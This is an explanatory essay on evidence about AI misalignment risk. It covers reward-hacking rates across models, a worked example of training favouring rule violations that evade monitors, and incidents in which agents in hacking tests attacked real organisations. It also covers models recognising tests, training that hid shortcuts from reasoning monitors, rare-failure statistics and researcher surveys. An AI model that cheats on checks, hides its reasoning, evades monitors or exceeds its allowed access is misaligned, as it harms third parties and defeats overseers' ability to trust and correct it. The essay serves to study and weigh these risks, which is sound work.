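The exact order near the top of the table is uncertain because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too big to be due to chance, so any general statement about how often "AI" cheats is nearly useless.

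Some of the largest differences are between models from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. This fits Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers keep reducing the problem, and Greenblatt's forecast that companies would fix faults of this kind. But a low cheating rate on tasks that Gray Swan can check is weak evidence of how a model behaves on work that nobody can easily check, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test.

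Harder tests can give higher rates of cheating. In its hacking exercises, AISI counted any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action as cheating. Axios reports that by this standard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. These models are older than most in the table and were given different tasks, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports some cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

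Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A model's score when working alone could therefore be a poor guide to how a large team of its copies will behave.

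Most of the misbehaviour that people report in everyday use is minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common misbehaviour is.

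### Why cheating isn't a bid for power, and why it still worries people

An agent that cheats on a test is trying to pass it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one example, a model notices that a program can return "success" immediately when its input is empty, and concludes, "Let's hack." The model doesn't mention anything that happens after the test. A system that meant to take over would need a goal that lasted beyond the task and some reason to think power would help achieve it.

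Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains how training can produce rule-breaking even when the agent has no goal of breaking rules. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 points if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It completes the task 40 percent of the time if it obeys the rule and 90 percent if it doesn't, and the monitor catches one violation in five. On average, obeying the rule earns 0.4 points and breaking it earns 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 points, so training favours breaking it.

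A monitor that caught 30 percent of violations would reverse the result, since breaking the rule would then earn only 0.3 points. But the agent can learn to avoid the monitor. If practice cuts the detection rate to 10 percent, breaking the rule earns 0.7 points. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that separate lessons in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell them apart from real tasks.

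The same explanation seems to fit the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the popular term "rogue" for such agents because it treats software like a person and hides more important issues.

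Advocates who accept all this can still be alarmed, because the agents attacked a real company without seeking power over anyone. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR, discussed it in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), which includes the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Cheating can also lead to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the real tasks Anthropic uses. As it learned to cheat, it became severely misaligned in other ways. Garriga-Alonso finds the result encouraging because the researchers reduced this misalignment by telling the model that cheating was allowed, which gave it less reason to treat cheating as a sign that it was bad. Hubinger, who worked on the study, also considers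 this remedy useful, but for the easy version of the problem.

Greenblatt describes a longer route to takeover, extending Cotra's 2022 story to rewards people decide weeks or months later. The longer the delay, the more an agent gains from lasting control over the evidence, and eventually over the people who check it. No one has seen a model go that far, and Greenblatt attaches many caveats to the story. Anthropic has taken the general danger seriously enough to pause its riskiest training of this kind, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

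### Reasoning from language models or from superintelligence

In June 2026, the researcher Steven Byrnes tried to explain why intelligent people looking at the same models disagree so completely. Soares and Yudkowsky begin by asking what any superintelligent system would be like, while nearly everyone who works on language models begins with those models. Many of these people also worry about scheming AI, but they expect it to come from careless developers, bad actors or a race between companies. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it because nobody has any idea how to prevent it.

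Byrnes sympathizes with both sides but leans towards the pessimists. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* reports that he agreed with about 90 percent of their book. He thinks careful thought about superintelligence gives good reason to expect it to be a ruthless schemer unless somebody invents much better alignment methods.

This view is compatible with friendly chatbots if superintelligence learns differently. Language models get their grasp of human values from human writing, but in the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to resemble AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, without human examples to imitate. A superintelligence that learned mostly by trial and error might be more like AlphaGo Zero than Claude. Companies already train current models on human text first and then on rewards, so a lot depends on how far reward training can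 go before it overrides what the models learned from human text.

The strongest evidence for Garriga-Alonso's side would be models that stayed honest after far more training on long, open-ended tasks, particularly if experts later rechecked work that nobody could judge at the time and found it sound. The case would also be stronger if tools for reading a model's internal activity found no hidden goals, and if weaker models could reliably catch a stronger one that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

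Hubinger's fears would look much more realistic if one of those tools revealed that a model had hidden a long-term goal while passing every behavioural test. A less dramatic sign would be models cheating less on easily checked tasks but more on other tasks as training increased, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects.

None of this need change Soares and Yudkowsky's view much, because they can say that a language model is still too weak, or the wrong kind of system. A fairer test of their view would use small systems that learned mainly by trial and error. If these regularly became ruthless as they grew more capable, and the usual alignment training didn't help, that would support the pessimists in a way that evidence from today's chatbots can't. If the systems remained easy to correct, it would be harder to dismiss the good behaviour of language models as a lucky result of learning from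 human writing.

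## How rare failures can be severe and go unseen

A few thousand tests can show how often a model cheats, but they can easily miss something that happens once in a million tasks. Advocates who hold the rare-failure view worry about the small fraction of AI systems that could do severe harm through failures that testing misses. Someone can share that worry without having any opinion about superintelligence.

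### Dangerous systems and dangerous actions

The "small fraction" can be a fraction of systems or a fraction of actions. In the first case, most models are safe, but perhaps one in a hundred has a serious hidden fault, such as a goal it conceals. In the second, every model behaves well nearly all the time but occasionally does something very harmful.

The two readings call for different precautions. If one model in a hundred is faulty, withdrawing it removes the danger, but if all hundred fail occasionally, withdrawing one leaves 99 percent of the problem. More tests of the same model help reveal occasional failures, since each test is another chance to see one. They help much less with a model that behaves well whenever it is being watched, and testing the 99 sound models reveals little about the faulty one.

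Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. But if they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for context-dependent misalignment.

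A fault can be extremely rare overall but common in one setting. During a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and none of its usual hacking safeguards. Few customers would ever use it with that combination, so an average failure rate across all uses would have hidden the problem.

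### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates how a rare technology could be ruinous by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that greatly help people, and grey balls are ones that do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it", as quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the paper. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to caution. He also points out that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

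Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum summary, lists as "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary ingredients. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but the few who did would be enough to do it.

The hypothesis is conditional, like the other claims about what happens "by default". Bostrom says that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semianarchic default condition". In that condition, policing is limited, global government is weak, and people have very varied motives. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population as devastation, which is well short of extinction.

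The urn analogy fits the faulty-system reading best, with each new model or training method as another draw. But a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, which is a little like putting the ball back, though it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. How dangerous a model is also depends on what access people give it, whereas a ball's colour is fixed before it is drawn.

### What a clean record can show

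A long run of white balls is some evidence that black ones are rare. Statistics can show how much.

Suppose a model fails at random in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is below 5 percent when p is above about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests with no failures, a developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

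| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower or even zero. But a rate below these limits can still be dangerous. If a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90 percent chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no failures. The developer would need roughly 300,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. At the same rate, ten million uses would produce about 100 failures, and a service that handles a billion requests a day reaches ten million in about 15 minutes.

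The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, and that somebody recognises every failure. AI tests often violate all three assumptions. For example, testing ten thousand small variations on 50 situations gives very little evidence about how a system will behave in a different situation.

### The arithmetic of many systems

Similar arithmetic applies to a large number of models. If each of n models independently has a chance p of containing a severe hidden fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 models and a 1 percent chance for each, this is about 63 percent. At least one model would probably be faulty, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own was almost certainly sound.

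The models are not really independent, though. Companies train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, so a fault in one is a reason to suspect the others. Suppose the 100 models belong to ten families of ten, and a fault affects either a whole family or none of it. That leaves only ten independent chances of a fault, so the probability of at least one falls to about 10 percent. If a fault affects either all 100 models or none, the probability is 1 percent.

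Shared causes make a fault less likely to occur but more widespread if it does. The lower likelihood is less reassuring than it sounds, because the expected number of faulty models is one in every case. If only one model in 100 is faulty, the other 99 might catch it, but 100 models with the same blind spot would all miss the same fault.

There is evidence that models from different companies share faults. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated AISI's hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people after giving invalid reasons for thinking they were simulated. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

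Models can also share a faulty environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

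A severe fault causes a catastrophe only if something triggers it while the model has enough access to do great damage, the safeguards fail, and people can't contain the result. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of a severe fault, and a faulty model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each model's risk of causing a catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02 percent. Across 100 independent models, the risk is about 2 percent, compared with 63 percent if every severe fault caused a catastrophe. Nobody has measured a faulty model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and it would probably be higher for more capable models with more access.

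### Forecasting failures that tests haven't found

Developers can learn more from a small test than whether a failure occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, used the fact that a language model's answers vary. The same request might get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. They call the chance that a particular request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Testing each request once will usually miss a small elicitation probability, but researchers can often calculate it from the model's probabilities for each word, or estimate it by repeating the request many times.

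They examine how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare it is for a request to score that high. They then extend the line to much larger numbers of requests. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

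Each row of this invented example gives a group size and the elicitation probability that only the riskiest request in a group of that size would be expected to reach.

| Size of group | Elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001% (10^−8) | Measured |
| 100 | 0.01% (10^−4) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% (10^−2) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% (10^−1) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% (10^−0.5) | Forecast |

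The exponent halves each time the group grows tenfold. A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would probably see no failures, but could still forecast that the worst of 100,000 requests would cause a failure about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. Theirs were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

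In another experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved gaining power, avoiding a shutdown, or moving itself or important information elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, with average errors of 14 and 18 points. These are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

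The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is again about 63 percent.

These results are useful, but they don't show that anyone can forecast catastrophes. The largest groups were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular models answer billions of requests. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does as an agent. The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the sample, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses. Researchers must decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so they could miss a kind of failure nobody had thought of.

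### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes that assumption less reliable. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

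The worst case would be a model that never failed when it suspected a test. If it suspected 96 percent of tests, only 400 out of 10,000 would show how it behaves in use. Suppose it failed once in every 1,000 tasks that it thought were real. The 10,000 tests would then have about a two in three chance of showing no failures, but the model could fail 10,000 times in 10 million real uses. A developer who saw no failures and applied the 3/n rule to all 10,000 tests would think the rate was below 1 in 3,000.

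The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and it can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistent behaviour evaluation invariance. If a model has this property, its awareness doesn't undermine the test.

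Anthropic has looked for signs that awareness of being tested affects its models' choices. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a separate AI judge scored the results. According to cheema, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

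A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In AISI's July incident, the model's belief that its targets were simulated served as an excuse to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

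### When training hides the warning signs

Developers use other AI systems to check models' written reasoning for signs of problems. This works best when the reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing, but training can make it a less accurate record.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for openly discussing a shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

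Anyone who read only the reasoning could have thought the problem was going away while it was getting worse. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes it more likely that the pressure caused the model to mention them less. Still, this was one small run, and most of the shortcuts remained visible at the end of it. The result doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone, since training would favour leaving shortcuts unmentioned whenever that scored better.

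Reasoning text may also become less informative because models need to write down less of their reasoning, which leaves less to check. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that the previous best was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning.

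### Whether this is an ordinary engineering problem

Cars, medicines and aircraft also fail in rare ways that tests don't find. Engineers monitor them in use, investigate accidents and repair the faults, and few people call this an emergency. A critic can reasonably ask why AI needs anything more.

Many hidden faults in AI models probably do some damage but don't stay hidden for long. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks will, on average, first fail after about 100,000 uses, which is 1 percent of the way to 10 million. If somebody notices that failure and the developer fixes the cause quickly, most of the other 99 failures expected over 10 million uses never happen. Releasing a model to a small group of customers first makes it easier to catch and fix the fault early.

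AISI's response to its own incident looks much like ordinary engineering. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

But fixing the surroundings doesn't settle what the incidents reveal about the models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company said recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Engineering should work this way, with failures far short of a catastrophe changing the estimate of how likely one is.

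Monitoring and repair only work on failures that somebody notices. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access, through about 141,000 test records, found three of its four incidents but missed one from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it does not give a failure rate, because many of those records came from models that had no internet access. It also shows how much work it can take to find a few incidents afterwards.

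Repairing an AI system can also make its faults harder to find, as in Google's training run. Replacing a cracked part in a machine doesn't usually make cracks in the other parts harder to find. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many ways of monitoring AI are new and their limits poorly understood.

The objection is weakest where the first failure does irreversible harm, because learning from that failure comes too late to prevent it. A developer can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. To keep the chance of even one such failure in 10 million uses below 5 percent, the failure rate would have to be under about 1 in 200 million. Showing this by testing alone would take around 600 million tests without a failure.

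Other industries do manage irreversible dangers. Nuclear engineers rely on an understanding of the materials, generous safety margins and several barriers that are unlikely to fail together, rather than building thousands of power stations to measure how often they melt down. Three independent safeguards that each miss one failure in 100 would together miss one in a million.

AI developers can use barriers too, such as limits on what a model can access, human approval before it takes a dangerous step, and security systems that don't depend on AI. But they understand their systems less well, because nobody knows in detail why a large model does what it does. Their barriers also may not be independent of each other. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to check another. If both agents have learned the same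 blind spot, the check may add very little.

Harm can be irreversible without ending civilisation. If an AI agent's mistake at a hospital kills a patient, nothing can undo the death, but investigators can still find the cause and protect other patients. Recovery is impossible only when the harm is so large, or spreads so quickly, that people can no longer respond. On METR's evidence, today's agents couldn't cause such harm by escaping control. The case for treating AI differently from other engineering therefore depends mostly on how much power and access future systems will have, and on whether developers can find their faults before they get it.

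## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

Surveys suggest that most AI safety advocates put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 50 percent, and that most AI researchers put it lower still. At a meeting of prominent advocates in February 2026, the median estimate was 25 percent. Among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median in 2023 was usually 5 percent. Many of these researchers expected AI to do more good than harm, and most experts on a large forecasting panel expect the same.

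### Advocates

The best recent figures for advocates come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100, and 59 people let them publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people answered 70 percent or more, which partly explains why the mean is well above the median.

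The typical attendee seems to have thought catastrophe was less likely than not. About a quarter put the chance at 50 percent or higher, and nobody put it below 5 percent.

The question didn't mention AI, so these answers are not quite values of p(doom). Respondents could include a nuclear war or a pandemic, which makes each answer an upper limit on that person's estimate for AI alone up to 2100. They also differed on what counts as disempowerment. One person put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

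Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted their field to do more about people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. They may still have thought this risk important, because the question was about how to change current spending, and some may have felt that other dangers were more neglected.

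One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, asked them to read essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the essays. The essays mostly relate to the poll result about seizing power, and it's less clear that they would have changed anyone's estimate of the total risk.

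Another critic named several groups whose leading thinkers the summit might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. The sample is a reasonable guide to one influential part of the movement but a poor guide to experts in general, because people rarely become leaders in preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely.

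Field (2025) surveyed a smaller set of safety researchers among 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, and 10 percent responded. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, at most ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was also affiliated.

Field asked when people should build AGI, and most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". They could have chosen "never", so the answer suggests that most of them think AGI could be safe enough to build one day. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is stricter than many definitions.

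Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. They disagreed almost as strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. The three groups were close on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, with averages of 3.71 for safety researchers, 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for people in industry. The survey included so few safety researchers that one person's answer could noticeably change their average, so only the largest gaps mean much.

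Across the whole sample, the least worried people also knew least about the theory of AI safety. For instance, 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, one of the theses in Bostrom's argument. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That might help, but the correlation doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, since people who already worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

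### AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone who had recently published in one of six leading conferences or journals and whose address they could find. Of these, 2,778 people (15 percent) responded.

For one question, respondents assumed that someone would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most (68.3 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48.4 percent, or about a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484), gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

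Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 58.6 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Among all respondents, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. One respondent in ten gave 25 percent or more. Few of these researchers can have held a view close to the near-certainty view. The question told them to assume that someone would build such powerful AI, so doubt about that doesn't explain their low estimates. Some may have had in mind a system much less capable than the superintelligence that Soares and Yudkowsky write about.

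Other surveys have found the same mixture of hope and fear. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share who were simply positive. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should take such risks into account. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve research.

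Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| What might cause the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
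| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last result is odd because losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the gap probably isn't due to chance, because the 2022 survey produced the same two medians of 5 and 10 percent. Describing a specific route to disaster seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. The exact medians therefore deserve little weight, but in all three versions the typical researcher didn't consider the risk negligible.

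This survey is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, respondents expected it to be 22 years before AI could prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano cited hundreds of new mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems as a reason for greater concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the research group's surveys, said in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon". The 2023 results appear to be the latest the group has published.

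### Objections to how Grace asked

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace invited, but he declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

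Dietterich is right that the answers to that question are conditional, and a headline that leaves out the condition will mislead readers. But the three extinction questions were about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and didn't tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. Their medians were no lower, so his objection doesn't explain the 5 percent. However, the extinction questions came near the end of the survey, and earlier questions about superhuman machines might have made such machines seem more likely.

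He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. This broader complaint is harder to answer because nobody asked them to justify their figures. He would prefer research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to treating AI researchers as though their expertise lets them predict the future.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. Scientific American reports his complaint that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair criticism of the questions' clarity, but more specific questions might not have produced lower estimates, since the one version that mentioned a cause, losing control of AI, had the highest median.

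In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted as strongly, a median of 5 percent, or 1 in 20, could fall to something like 1 in 20 million.

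Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are that fragile. In the AI Impacts reply, she points out that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 percent would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't, even though they were more likely to have come across other examples of rare events. These are good reasons to think that most respondents didn't really mean "one in a million". They don't show that 5 percent is accurate, and Grace herself says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates.

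Some critics also suspect that people who feared AI were more likely to take part, and AI Impacts has received money from funders concerned about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that Grace had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply to an unexpected email.

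Self-selection by worried researchers can't explain the survey's 5 percent median, although nobody knows what the 85 percent of invited researchers who didn't take part would have said. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end. The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent, and people with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm.

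Grace acknowledges that combining two outcomes in "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a weakness. Some respondents wrote that they were thinking of something other than extinction. The common headline that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates their answers.

### Why only 3 percent named existential risk

In the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. This does not refute Grace's 5 percent median, because the two surveys asked different questions.

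Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90 percent chance that criminals will use it for fraud on a huge scale. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5 percent, but all 100 might name fraud if asked for their biggest worry. Someone else who thinks extinction has only a 1 percent chance might still worry about it more than anything else.

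Researchers in Grace's survey, which produced the 5 percent median, were also very worried about ordinary harms. She and her colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about deepfakes, partly because they expect them sooner or have already seen them. An advocate might think this irrational, but neither survey can show what people ought to worry about most.

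The 3 percent is also a narrow count. In the London survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer, and a researcher assigned each answer by hand to up to three of about 50 categories. Even the most common category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, and a separate category for alignment and control accounted for 4.0 percent. Adding the smaller categories for advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety brings the total to at most 12 percent, since some answers may have fallen into more than one of these categories.

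Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she mentions the larger group who worried about control or alignment, but still concludes that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns. That fairly describes what researchers worry about most, but her subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is a stronger claim than the survey question can support. She adds that few respondents who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so some may have been thinking of engineered viruses and others of scams.

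O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" instead of potential superintelligence. But 51 percent of the researchers they surveyed agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the survey didn't define the term. Only 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed.

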